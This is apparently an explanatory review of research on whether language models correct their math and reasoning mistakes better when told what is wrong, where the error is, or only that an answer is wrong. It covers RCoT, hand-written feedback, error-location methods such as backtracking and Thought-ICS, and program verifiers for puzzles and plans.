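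A correct solution can also fail the comparison if the problem includes numbers that don't matter, because a good solution leaves them out and the reconstruction will then lack them. The prompt in step 2 therefore tells ChatGPT to list only conditions relevant to the calculation. But a model that misjudged what was relevant when solving the problem may misjudge it again here.

Xue and colleagues support the basic idea by measuring how closely the reconstructions resemble the originals. On AQuA and Date, where ChatGPT is least accurate, the similarity scores are 84 and 79 out of 100, compared with 92 to 94 on the other five benchmarks. These two are also the only multiple-choice sets, which may explain their lower similarity scores instead. Among the other five, similarity varies by less than two points while accuracy ranges from 76.7% to 90.3%. A better test would compare right and wrong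 solutions to problems from the same benchmark.

### Removing the explanation, then the verdict

To find out whether the detail mattered, Xue and colleagues shortened the message in two stages. They first removed the explanation, then the verdict as well, which left only the recheck prompt.

| Message to ChatGPT | Which answers receive it | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79.0% | 51.3% | 76.7% |
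| Verdict and explanation | Those RCoT flags | 82.0% | 55.5% | 79.6% |
| Verdict only | Those RCoT flags | 80.0% | 52.3% | 78.9% |
| Recheck prompt | All | 79.3% | 42.7% | 77.6% |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the fairest, because the same detector chose the answers and only the message changed. The explanation added 2.0 points on GSM8K, 3.2 on AQuA and 0.7 on SVAMP. These gains are small. GSM8K and SVAMP scores are averages over three random sets of 256 problems, so the gains there amount to about 15 and 5 problems out of 768. AQuA has only 254 test problems, so the gain there is about eight problems.

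The table doesn't show how the explanation helped. It may have led ChatGPT to correct more wrong answers, or to keep right answers that RCoT had flagged by mistake, since a model can check a specific complaint and reject it. Telling these effects apart would require the correction and corruption rates, which the paper doesn't report.

Between the third and fourth rows, the message loses its verdict and also starts going to every answer, including all the right ones. The fall in AQuA accuracy from 52.3% to 42.7% is therefore weak evidence about the value of a verdict. It mainly shows that asking ChatGPT to recheck right answers is risky on multiple-choice questions, since the prompt must have turned at least 17% of those right answers into wrong ones. The recheck prompt did more damage when the original prompt included worked examples, lowering AQuA accuracy from 53.3% to 26.3%, while RCoT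 raised it to 57.1%.

The small open model LLaMA-13B-Chat showed a similar contrast on the Date set of calendar questions. The recheck prompt lowered its accuracy from 52.4% to 27.0%, while RCoT raised it from 52.4% to 55.3%.

In one GSM8K problem, ninety people split into groups of nine, and in three fifths of the groups each member brings back two seashells. ChatGPT counted two shells per group and answered 12. After the recheck prompt, it apologised, repeated the same calculation and answered 12 again. RCoT's feedback listed "each group brought back 2 seashells" as a wrong condition but did not give the correct one. ChatGPT then multiplied six groups by nine members by two shells and got the correct answer, 108.

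### Feedback written by hand

RCoT can fail because it misses an error or describes it badly. To see what better feedback could do, Xue and colleagues read ChatGPT's GSM8K solutions and wrote explanations of the errors themselves. They also tried giving only the verdict, without an explanation. The table compares these results with those from RCoT's automatic feedback.

| Who wrote the feedback | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
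|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, using RCoT | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| The researchers | 86.3% | 94.6% |

Grade-school problems are easy for adults, so the researchers could tell which solutions were wrong, and their verdicts were in effect oracle labels. If they sent feedback only on wrong solutions, revision could not spoil a right one, and the repaired share of the initial errors follows directly:

- verdict only: (86.3 − 79.0) / 21.0 = 35%
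- verdict and explanation: (94.6 − 79.0) / 21.0 = 74%

The paper gives neither the sample size for this test nor the accuracy before revision on the same problems, so both shares are approximate. They would be 40% and 77% if the starting accuracy were 77%, and 28% and 72% if it were 81%. The 8.3-point gap between the two kinds of feedback doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Even on a single set of 256 problems, the gap would be 21 problems, which is hard to attribute to chance.

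The 35% of answers repaired after the verdict may simply come from trying again. That figure happens to match the share that GPT-3.5 repaired in the labelled runs by Huang and colleagues, where majority votes implied that two fresh attempts would have fixed at least 25%. No one tested fresh attempts on the problems used here.

The explanation is harder to dismiss in this way. In the same experiments by Huang and colleagues, a vote over nine answers scored 88.2%, so nine fresh attempts with an answer key would have repaired at least half of the errors. Hand-written explanations repaired about three quarters in one revision. More attempts with a key might have done as well, but with many more calls to the model. The explanations also took human work, since a person had to read each solution and find the mistake.

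### How much did the explanations give away?

A person who knows the answer can easily include part of it in the feedback, and the two published examples differ in how much of it they include. In one, Kelly has 22 Nintendo games and the question is how many she must buy to have 140 left. ChatGPT took this to mean 140 more games and answered 140. The researchers replied that the problem "doesn't mean that she desires 140 more games". ChatGPT still had to work out what the sentence did mean, set up a new equation and solve it to get 118. RCoT's own feedback on this problem worked equally well.

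The other problem describes a series of 11 books and 17 movies, says "you" have read 7 books and watched 21 movies, and asks how many more movies than books that is. Because the series has only 17 movies, ChatGPT treated some of the 21 as repeats, counted 17 and answered 10. RCoT's feedback addressed a different point, whether the person had all the books, and ChatGPT repeated its answer. The researchers wrote that the size of the series was irrelevant and that only the numbers read and watched mattered, which makes the answer 21 − 7 = 14.

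The second message tells ChatGPT how to solve the problem as well as what went wrong. A control experiment could have measured how much this contributed. Adding the same sentence to the original problem, and having ChatGPT solve it without seeing its first attempt, would show whether the hint alone was enough. Xue and colleagues didn't try this, so some of the 74% may be the effect of a good hint rather than of correcting a mistake. (Models that see the answer key can also write such hints, which a later section covers.)

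### Which errors RCoT finds

Xue and colleagues also sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong solutions by cause and checked whether RCoT had identified the cause.

| Cause | Wrong solutions | Cause found by RCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as calculation or logic | 55 | 0 |

RCoT found 26 of the 100 causes, all of them among the 45 misreadings. It missed the other 55 because it looks for differences between the original problem and one rebuilt from the solution. If a solution uses the right conditions but adds them up wrongly, the two problems are identical. Xue and colleagues suggest having the model write programs to prevent calculation errors. They also conclude that RCoT is better at finding overlooked conditions and misread questions than invented conditions, but the first two groups contain only 14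 cases, so the difference may be chance.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the hand-written test. If 45% of the errors are misreadings, correcting all of them would raise accuracy from 79.0% to about 88.5%, but the researchers' explanations raised it to 94.6%. The paper doesn't state which benchmark the 100 solutions came from, so misreadings may be more common on GSM8K. If they aren't, the researchers must also have explained many calculation and logic errors, although the paper describes their feedback as addressing misread conditions and questions.

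RCoT's limited coverage could explain most of its shortfall compared with human feedback. Suppose it flags 26% of the wrong answers, and its messages work as well on those as hand-written ones. Verdicts should then add 26% of 7.3 points, or 1.9, and explanations 26% of 15.6 points, or 4.1. The actual gains were 1.0 and 3.0, each about one point lower than predicted. False alarms would account for the difference if they spoiled a little over 1% of the right answers in each case. The estimate is rough, because it applies the 100 sorted errors to GSM8K and assumes that RCoT flagged an error only when it found the cause. But it suggests that RCoT's main weakness is finding errors, and that ChatGPT's explanations are quite good when it finds them.

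The error analysis covers only wrong solutions, so it gives no direct count of false alarms.

### When the comparison is careless

RCoT compares conditions one at a time because comparing whole problems works badly. Xue and colleagues tested a version that skips the lists of conditions and asks ChatGPT to compare the original problem directly with the reconstruction. They also tested removing only the question comparison and removing only the condition comparison.

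| Version | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 79.0% | 51.3% | 76.7% |
| RCoT | 82.0% | 55.5% | 79.6% |
| Without comparing questions | 80.9% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| Without comparing conditions | 80.1% | 53.5% | 78.1% |
| Comparing whole problems | 74.2% | 49.6% | 76.1% |

Each partial version still beat no revision, but comparing whole problems lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. In the published example of this failure, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3, but the reconstruction groups all the items. ChatGPT missed this difference when it compared whole problems but found it when it compared conditions one at a time. Missing an error only leaves a wrong answer unchanged, so the example doesn't explain the drop. To lower accuracy by 4.8 points on GSM8K, the feedback must have made at least 6% of the right answers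 wrong, so comparing whole problems must also have raised many false alarms.

Bad detailed feedback can therefore be worse than none. It is less clear whether the false details caused the harm, because each message also contained a false verdict. Responding to the same answers with only "your answer is wrong" would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

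### Do newer models need to be told?

All these results come from 2023 models, and nobody seems to have directly replicated them on recent ones. Recent models make too few errors on GSM8K for a replication there. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 96% in a single pass, higher than ChatGPT scored with a person explaining its mistakes.

Newer models also misread problems less often. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, collected about 305,000 wrong solutions by 15 models to problems from GSM8K, SVAMP, AQuA and MATH. GPT-4o described the errors, and a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptions. "Misunderstanding of problem requirements" made up 11.9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors and 4.8% of o1-mini's. The number of these errors fell from 10,907 to 1,699, a factor of more than six,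 while total errors fell by a factor of about 2.6. The categories overlap, and GPT-4o's descriptions may be wrong in places. Still, feedback about misread requirements probably has fewer errors to correct than in 2023, even on harder problems.

Two later studies tested whether it helps to name the type of error, which is less specific than naming the condition. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 plant one error of a known type in each of 1,800 correct solutions. On the GSM8K half, naming the type raised GPT-3.5's correction rate from 29.6% to 47.7%, but GPT-4's only from 90.1% to 92.2%. Naming the type also told the model that the solution contained an error, which the prompt without the type left it to decide, so the gain can't be attributed to the type alone.

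Gemini Pro's results varied particularly widely between prompts. Naming the type raised its correction rate from 11.7% to 84.4% with one prompt, but only from 24.8% to 28.3% with another. One of the prompts included worked examples, but two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which one.

Across both halves of the data, the six models corrected about 37% of both the planted values that contradicted the problem and the invented statements, but only 19% of the calculation errors. The kind of misreading RCoT targets was thus among the easier errors to fix, at least when another model had planted it.

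*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effect of naming the error type from the effect of saying that the solution is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o corrected other models' wrong solutions, with and without being told the error type that human annotators had assigned. In both versions, being asked to correct a solution presumably implied that it was wrong. People also graded the corrections.

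| Type of error | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, type named | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 80.3% | 81.9% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Calculation | 71.2% | 73.0% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Expression | 96.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

The gains are between 0.5 and 1.8 points. Liang and colleagues report that the gain for calculation errors is statistically significant, but the benchmark has 232 solutions with such errors, so 1.8 points is only about four solutions. The sample is also uncertain, since GPT-4o can't score 99.0% on the 61 solutions with expression errors unless the score is an average of several gradings.

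This doesn't contradict the 2023 result. Under that paper's rules, a solution that starts from a wrong equation has a logic error, so a misread condition would usually fall into that group. The label "logic error" gives the model much less information than "the problem gives 15 pounds per box". The models also repaired most of the solutions without the label, so it had less room to help. ChatGPT repaired only about 35% of its GSM8K errors when told only that it was wrong. However, it was correcting its own mistakes, while these models were correcting mistakes by other models, some of them much weaker.

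### Checking the answer against the conditions

Later methods keep RCoT's idea of working backwards but start from the final answer. In *ProgCo* (2025), the model writes a program that takes the answer and tests whether the other conditions in the problem hold. For Lana's nickels, such a program could multiply 14 stacks by 8 and find that she would need 112 nickels, but she has only 72. Unlike RCoT, this check can also catch calculation errors. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) uses a related check, in which the model checks that it used each stated condition where needed, to catch a dropped coupon or tax.

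In *BiVerify*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined a backward check of the answer with a forward check of the reasoning, and gave the model tools for exact algebra and arithmetic. When a check fails, the model gets specific feedback, such as the condition that the answer violates or the first claim that doesn't hold, and then revises. The process allows up to four checks. The researchers tested it on 170 competition problems in seven settings, including models with thinking mode on and off.

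| Setting | First answer | Backward check only | Forward check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, thinking off | 22.9% | 29.4% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low thinking | 50.6% | 61.2% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking off | 44.1% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, high thinking | 88.8% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| Average of all seven settings | 45.6% | 54.4% | 61.4% | 65.7% |

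With both checks, the models corrected 40.3% of their wrong answers and made 4.1% of their right ones wrong. In the same tests, ProgCo corrected 9.4% and made 3.7% wrong. The additional gain therefore came from correcting more wrong answers, since the share of right answers lost was almost the same.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the feedback. The checks also give the model more time to reason, and the largest gains came with thinking off. For DeepSeek, turning thinking on raised accuracy from 44.1% to 88.8% without revision, far more than the two checks achieved with it off. With thinking on, the checks added nothing. Zou and colleagues limited the number of rounds but didn't match token use across methods, and they didn't test a version where a failed check returned only a verdict. Their results show that recent models can gain from checks against the stated conditions, but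 not whether naming the violated condition works better than only saying the answer is wrong.

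## Telling the model where the error is

An error location, such as "The first error is in the second step", is more specific than a verdict. It reveals less of the solution than an explanation of a misread condition, so a gain from it is easier to interpret.

An error's location can also help without being shown to the model, because a program can delete the solution from the marked step onwards and have the model continue from what is left. In a 2023 experiment that did this, restarting from the true error location fixed about twice as many wrong answers as restarting from a random one. When models had to find their own errors, the results ranged from clear harm to moderate gains.

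### Marking the first mistake

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, built BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four kinds, at least three people marked the first step in each solution that contained a mistake, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles.

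A solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. In one example, PaLM 2 has to sort *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity*. Its fourth step leaves out *hypochlorite*, but the final list has all four words in the right order. An error location therefore shows where the reasoning went wrong, while an oracle label only shows whether the final answer is correct.

Tyen and colleagues asked five models to give the number of the first wrong step in a solution, or "No" if there was none. Given a whole solution at once, GPT-4 was right 39.8% of the time on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 10.4%. Checking one step per call raised GPT-4's accuracy to 52.9%, the best overall score.

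Checking more closely also caused more false alarms. On bracket solutions without a mistake, GPT-4 accepted 98% when it saw the whole solution, 79% when it judged each step separately, and 14% when it reasoned about each step before judging it. On bracket solutions with a mistake, its accuracy with the same three methods was 7%, 41% and 44%. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra call is another chance for a false alarm. These solutions average 24.5 steps, so a check that wrongly rejects only 3% of correct steps would flag about half of the solutions without a mistake.

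### Going back to the mistake

To test repair separately, Tyen and colleagues used the marked locations in a procedure called *backtracking*:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).
2. A program deletes the first wrong step and everything after it. A solution without a mistake stays as it is.
3. PaLM 2 writes the deleted step again at temperature 1, which allows variation. It gets up to eight tries to produce a step that differs from the old one.
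4. PaLM 2 completes the solution at temperature 0.

As a control, they ran the same procedure with random locations.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
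| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

On every task, giving the model the true location repaired more errors than giving it a random one, so the gain doesn't come only from having another try. But the random control is at a disadvantage, because a location after the mistake leaves the mistake in the text, and a location on a sound step pushes the model to write something different there. A better control, which Tyen and colleagues did not include, would have been a fresh solution to every problem the model got wrong. That would show how much the location helps beyond knowing that the answer is wrong.

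Even with the true error locations, backtracking made some right answers wrong, because it also revises solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. This affected at most six solutions per task, since the dataset deliberately contains few right answers. Using the rates for shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

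### How accurate a locator has to be

Tyen and colleagues then simulated locators that were right only some of the time. On most tasks, the locator had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers made wrong.

That threshold is only a rough guide. On three of the five tasks, revising at random locations already fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. By the break-even condition, a model that starts above 50% accuracy needs a better error locator.

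They also trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, using four tasks for training and the fifth for testing. It beat the much larger PaLM 2, which was prompted with three examples, on four of the five tasks. However, its accuracy ranged from 6.0% to 37.7%, well short of the threshold.

Reasoning models have since reached it on most of these tasks. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran newer models on the same dataset in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* For GPT-4, the table below uses the best of the three prompts that Tyen and colleagues tried.

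| Task | GPT-4, whole solution | GPT-4, best prompt | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 53.2% | 64.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 66.9% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 66.7% | 88.7% |

von Recum and colleagues compare the new models only with GPT-4's whole-solution scores, which exaggerates the progress on shuffled objects. On arithmetic and brackets the progress is large by either measure. The claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors is therefore out of date for the best models on these puzzles, though the errors they found were PaLM 2's and not their own. Students' maths solutions seem to be harder: *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to place the first error, and that a corrected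 version of the student's own solution made it easier.

### A model's guess at its own error

In the experiment on harder GSM8K problems described earlier, Li gave each model its own guess at the error's location as a hint. In a separate test, the models could check and re-solve a problem for up to three rounds.

| Model | Wrong answers | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with own hint | Repaired in up to three rounds |
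|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) | 114 (67.9%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) | 90 (60.8%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) | 6 (20.0%) |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, the drop with a hint is too large to put down to chance.

Li did not compare the guesses with human annotations, so it isn't clear whether the models misidentified the faulty step or found it but failed to use that information. Li's models also revised with the whole faulty solution in view, whereas backtracking removes the error and everything built on it. This difference may matter, because a true location might have helped PaLM 2 less if its old solution had still been in view.

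Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often hints turn correct answers into wrong ones. A hint that wrongly points to an error in a correct solution could easily spoil it, so the effect on overall accuracy is unknown.

The three-round results look much better, but they report the highest correction rate reached in any round, and picking that round requires an answer key. Repeated tries explain most of the gain. If each try repaired errors at the rate in the "without a hint" column, three tries would repair 61% of GPT-3.5's errors and 64% of Claude's at least once, close to the 68% and 61% that Li measured. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 42%, about twice the measured 20%, so repeated tries helped less with its errors.

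### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li explains DeepSeek's result with the *error depth hypothesis*. It holds that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes, in which they misunderstand the problem or choose the wrong approach, while weaker models make more calculation errors, which they can fix by rechecking their answers. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

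The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one stronger model with 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for that model's correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, although Li's detection test suggests that they judge their own work poorly. DeepSeek's shares (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from all 30 errors, because six errors would be 20% and seven would be 23%. The shares fit a sample of 9, 18 or 27 errors.

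Other results suggest that calculation errors are not always the easiest to fix. In tests by Liang and colleagues, both correcting models fixed a smaller share of calculation errors than of logic errors.

A simpler explanation is that the problems a strong model gets wrong are the hardest ones in the set, whatever kind of mistake it makes on them. Some of the problems may also contain errors. If 2% of the 500 do, they could account for a third of DeepSeek's failures.

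### Splitting the reasoning into numbered thoughts

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tried to help models locate their own errors by changing how they write solutions. In their method, Thought-ICS ("Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts"), the model writes one thought at a time, each limited to a single observation, calculation or deduction, and a program numbers them. If the answer fails a check, the model names the first faulty thought, the program deletes it and everything after it, and the model continues from there. The loop can repeat up to ten times.

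One of their examples asks for the distance between two parallel lines. In step 3, Qwen2.5 32B used a method that doesn't give the distance. After being told that its answer was wrong, it identified step 4 as the error, so the retry kept the bad method and gave another wrong answer. On the next round it identified step 3, switched to a different formula and got the correct distance, 7. Picking a step too early is less harmful than picking one too late, because the model only redoes some correct work instead of keeping the error.

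Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of maths, science and commonsense questions. Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points when the verdicts came from an answer key. Those gains include the effect of up to ten retries checked against the key, and three of the six sets are multiple choice, where repeated verdicts help most. They compared the method with a vote over ten answers, made without the key, but not with ten fresh attempts checked against it.

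The main comparison allows Thought-ICS and Token-ICS the same number of retries. In Token-ICS, the model sees the same first solution as continuous text and has to quote the passage where the error begins. Thought-ICS corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions than Token-ICS.

The consensus of three Claude models served as the reference for judging the locations. With numbered thoughts, 65.5% of locations were at or before the first error, which leaves an error-free beginning to continue from. With quotations, 47.5% were. But 26.9% of the quotation attempts failed, compared with 0.8% of the numbered ones, and the quotation failures were mainly because the program couldn't find the quoted words in the solution. Without the failed attempts, the rates are about 65% for quotations and 66% for numbers.

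Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a reliable way to point at a step. Failed quotations also used up retries, leaving Token-ICS fewer chances to correct an answer. Using numbers may also improve judgment in models with at least 14 billion parameters. When both methods gave a usable location, these models pointed too late in 25% of cases with numbers and 30% with quotations. Smaller models showed no improvement.

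Model size made a larger difference. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5 7B pointed to a place after the first error in 66% of cases even with numbered thoughts, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did so in 8%.

Continuing from an error-free beginning led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as continuing from one that still contained an error. Part of that difference may arise because easy problems are easier both to diagnose and to solve. Models can also reach the right answer despite an error in the text. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step into models' reasoning on logic problems the models had already solved, QwQ-32B still got 99.8% right, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 63.4% right.

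### Carrying the diagnosis into the retry

The basic version of Thought-ICS uses the model's diagnosis only to choose where to cut the solution. Samanta and colleagues also tested a version, Thought-ICS-F, that keeps the diagnosis for later prompts. The model's check of its answer goes into the prompt for locating the error, and both the check and the reasoning about the location go into the prompt for the retry. Thought-ICS-F uses no answer key. Instead, the model checks its answer as in Chain-of-Verification, by answering verification questions without the solution in view.

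| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers accepted | Gain without diagnosis | Gain with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 54% | 76% | +3.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 68% | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 93% | +3.0 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 90% | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52% | 90% | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46% | 92% | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79% | 91% | +8.1 | +15.9 |
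| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 96% | +12.0 | +22.2 |

(Gains are in percentage points over the first answer.)

The diagnosis nearly doubled the gain for the two gpt-oss models, which are also the best at checking their answers. It helped the largest Llama and Qwen models a little, and it either had no effect on the others or made them worse. This fits Li's result, since a poor diagnosis in the prompt can mislead a model that would have done better without it.

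For gpt-oss, though, the diagnosis probably contains much more than the error's location. On AIME, gpt-oss-120b went from 32% to 59% when it retried with verdicts from the answer key and no diagnosis. With its own verdicts and diagnosis, it went from 28% to 83%. Its verdicts can't be better than the key's, so the text of the diagnosis must have made the difference. The researchers had left the model's separate reasoning blank when it wrote solutions, and its first answers averaged only about 530 tokens, while its checks averaged about 10,200. In a check that long, the model can solve the problem and include the solution in the diagnosis it gives to the retry.

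Self-Refine, which rewrites the whole answer, raised the same model from 28% to 78% on AIME. Across all six sets, Thought-ICS-F scored 2.4 points higher than Self-Refine for gpt-oss-120b and 1.1 points higher for gpt-oss-20b, and both differences could be due to chance. So going back to a particular step added little for the models that gained most. It seems to have mattered more for Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, where Thought-ICS-F beat Self-Refine by 3.7 points.

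Those two models might have done better with voting. In the answer-key experiment, voting over ten answers beat a single answer by 5.6 points for Qwen2.5 32B, while Thought-ICS-F gained 3.7. Both methods used about 550 tokens per answer. For gpt-oss-120b, voting gained 5.0 points and Thought-ICS-F gained 22.2, though Thought-ICS-F used about twice as many tokens.

### True and self-supplied locations

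Error locations that a model finds itself seem to work better than random ones, at least for some models. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up, *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, by training models on retries that started either from a self-located error or from a random step. Training with self-located errors gave better results on most benchmarks. On coding problems, about half of the trained model's locations were at or before the first error identified by Claude Opus 4.5. Four retries from those points produced a correct program 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the location was after the first error.

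Even an accurate error location doesn't help if the model can't write the correct next step. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 334 competition problems that a small Qwen3 model had failed 128 times each. The model located the first error in a failed solution by comparing it with a reference solution, which should be more accurate than guessing unaided. The researchers then gave the model 32 more attempts at each problem.

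| Starting point for the 32 attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The solution up to the located error | 31 |
| The same, plus a new step written without the reference solution | 47 |
| The same, plus a new step written with the reference solution | 80 |

Going back to the error did no better than starting again. The large gain came from a replacement step that drew on the reference solution, which is closer to giving the model a hint than to telling it where the error is. The counts should be treated as approximate because they don't match the paper's accuracy figures. Solving 40 problems once each would already be 0.37% of all attempts, but the paper reports 0.098%.

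The puzzles given to PaLM 2 were a more favourable case. They consisted of many small steps that the model could usually do, so an error was often a slip that a second try at the same step could fix. Nobody has compared true error locations, locations supplied by the model itself, and fresh attempts using the same model and problems. Puzzles and plans would suit this comparison because a program can report the first error without human annotators.

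## Puzzles and plans checked by a program

For some puzzles, a short program can act as a sound verifier without a solution to compare answers with. Unlike an answer key, it would be available in real use, and it can report the exact error. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used such programs to separate the effects of extra tries, a correct verdict and an explanation of the mistake. On three of their four tasks, GPT-4 did about as well without feedback as with it when it answered the same prompt repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. On the fourth, detailed feedback made a large difference.

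### Four tasks and their checkers

In the Game of 24, the program simplifies the proposed expression and checks that it equals 24 and uses exactly the four given numbers.

In graph colouring, the model gets a list of points (vertices) and the connections between them (edges). It must colour the vertices with a limited number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The program checks each edge by comparing the colours at its two ends.

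In Blocksworld, the task is to plan a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A program called VAL carries out the plan step by step and checks that each move is possible. For example, a block can be picked up only if nothing is on top of it. VAL also checks that the plan reaches the goal.

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its terms renamed. For instance, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a clear block becomes a "province". The prompt gives the rules, and the logic is unchanged, but common sense about blocks no longer helps.

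There were 100 problems of each kind, and GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds of feedback on each. Every new prompt contained all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In one colouring problem, GPT-4 gave vertices 9, 10, 11 and 13 the same colour, which broke the rule on three edges. These are the messages it could receive:

| Feedback | Content of the message |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "This is not correct", with a request for a correct colouring |
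| First error | An edge joins 9 and 11, which have the same colour |
| All errors | The same complaint about 9 and 11, 10 and 13, and 11 and 13 |
| GPT-4's own critique | Edges join 0 and 3, and 9 and 11, which have the same colours |

GPT-4's critique missed two of the three errors and invented another, since no edge joins 0 and 3.

### The results

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
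|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program, verdict only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program, all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Same prompt 15 times, program chooses | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Same prompt 25 times, program chooses | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Vote over 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

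(The Game of 24 is too simple for a separate all-errors message.)

Voting hardly changed the first-answer scores. GPT-4 was usually wrong on these tasks, and correct answers can also split the vote. With three colours, for example, swapping the colour names turns one correct colouring into six, and a vote that groups only identical answers counts each one separately.

### Why self-critique failed

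In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 also checked its own answers, and the loop stopped when it approved one. Stechly and colleagues tested this checking separately on a mixture of right and wrong answers. They then repeated the test, prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging each answer.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong accepted, step by step | Right rejected, step by step |
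|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 10.7% | 60.2% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 7.6% | 23.9% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 3.2% | about 75% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so the loop continued after nearly all of them. In an earlier experiment, reported in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of 100 self-critique loops but never recognised one. Only one of those loops counted as a success, because its correct colouring came in the last round, when the loop ended anyway.

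In the published transcript of one loop, GPT-4's second attempt broke the rule on only one edge, between vertices 3 and 11. Its critique missed that edge and instead flagged three pairs of vertices that no edge joins. The next attempt had two errors.

Self-critique failed on the Game of 24 for a different reason. The checker accepted 10.4% of wrong answers, which gives it an 81% chance of accepting at least one in 15, so most loops stopped too early. Checking step by step nearly eliminated this error and raised accuracy after self-critique from 3% to 32%, slightly above the 28% reached when the model made 15 attempts without feedback and a program chose among them. The drop in accuracy on this task was therefore mostly due to a poor checking prompt, though the better prompt needed 17 times as many output tokens. Step-by-step checking didn't help with graph colouring, where accuracy fell to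 zero, or improve on the 55% in Blocksworld.

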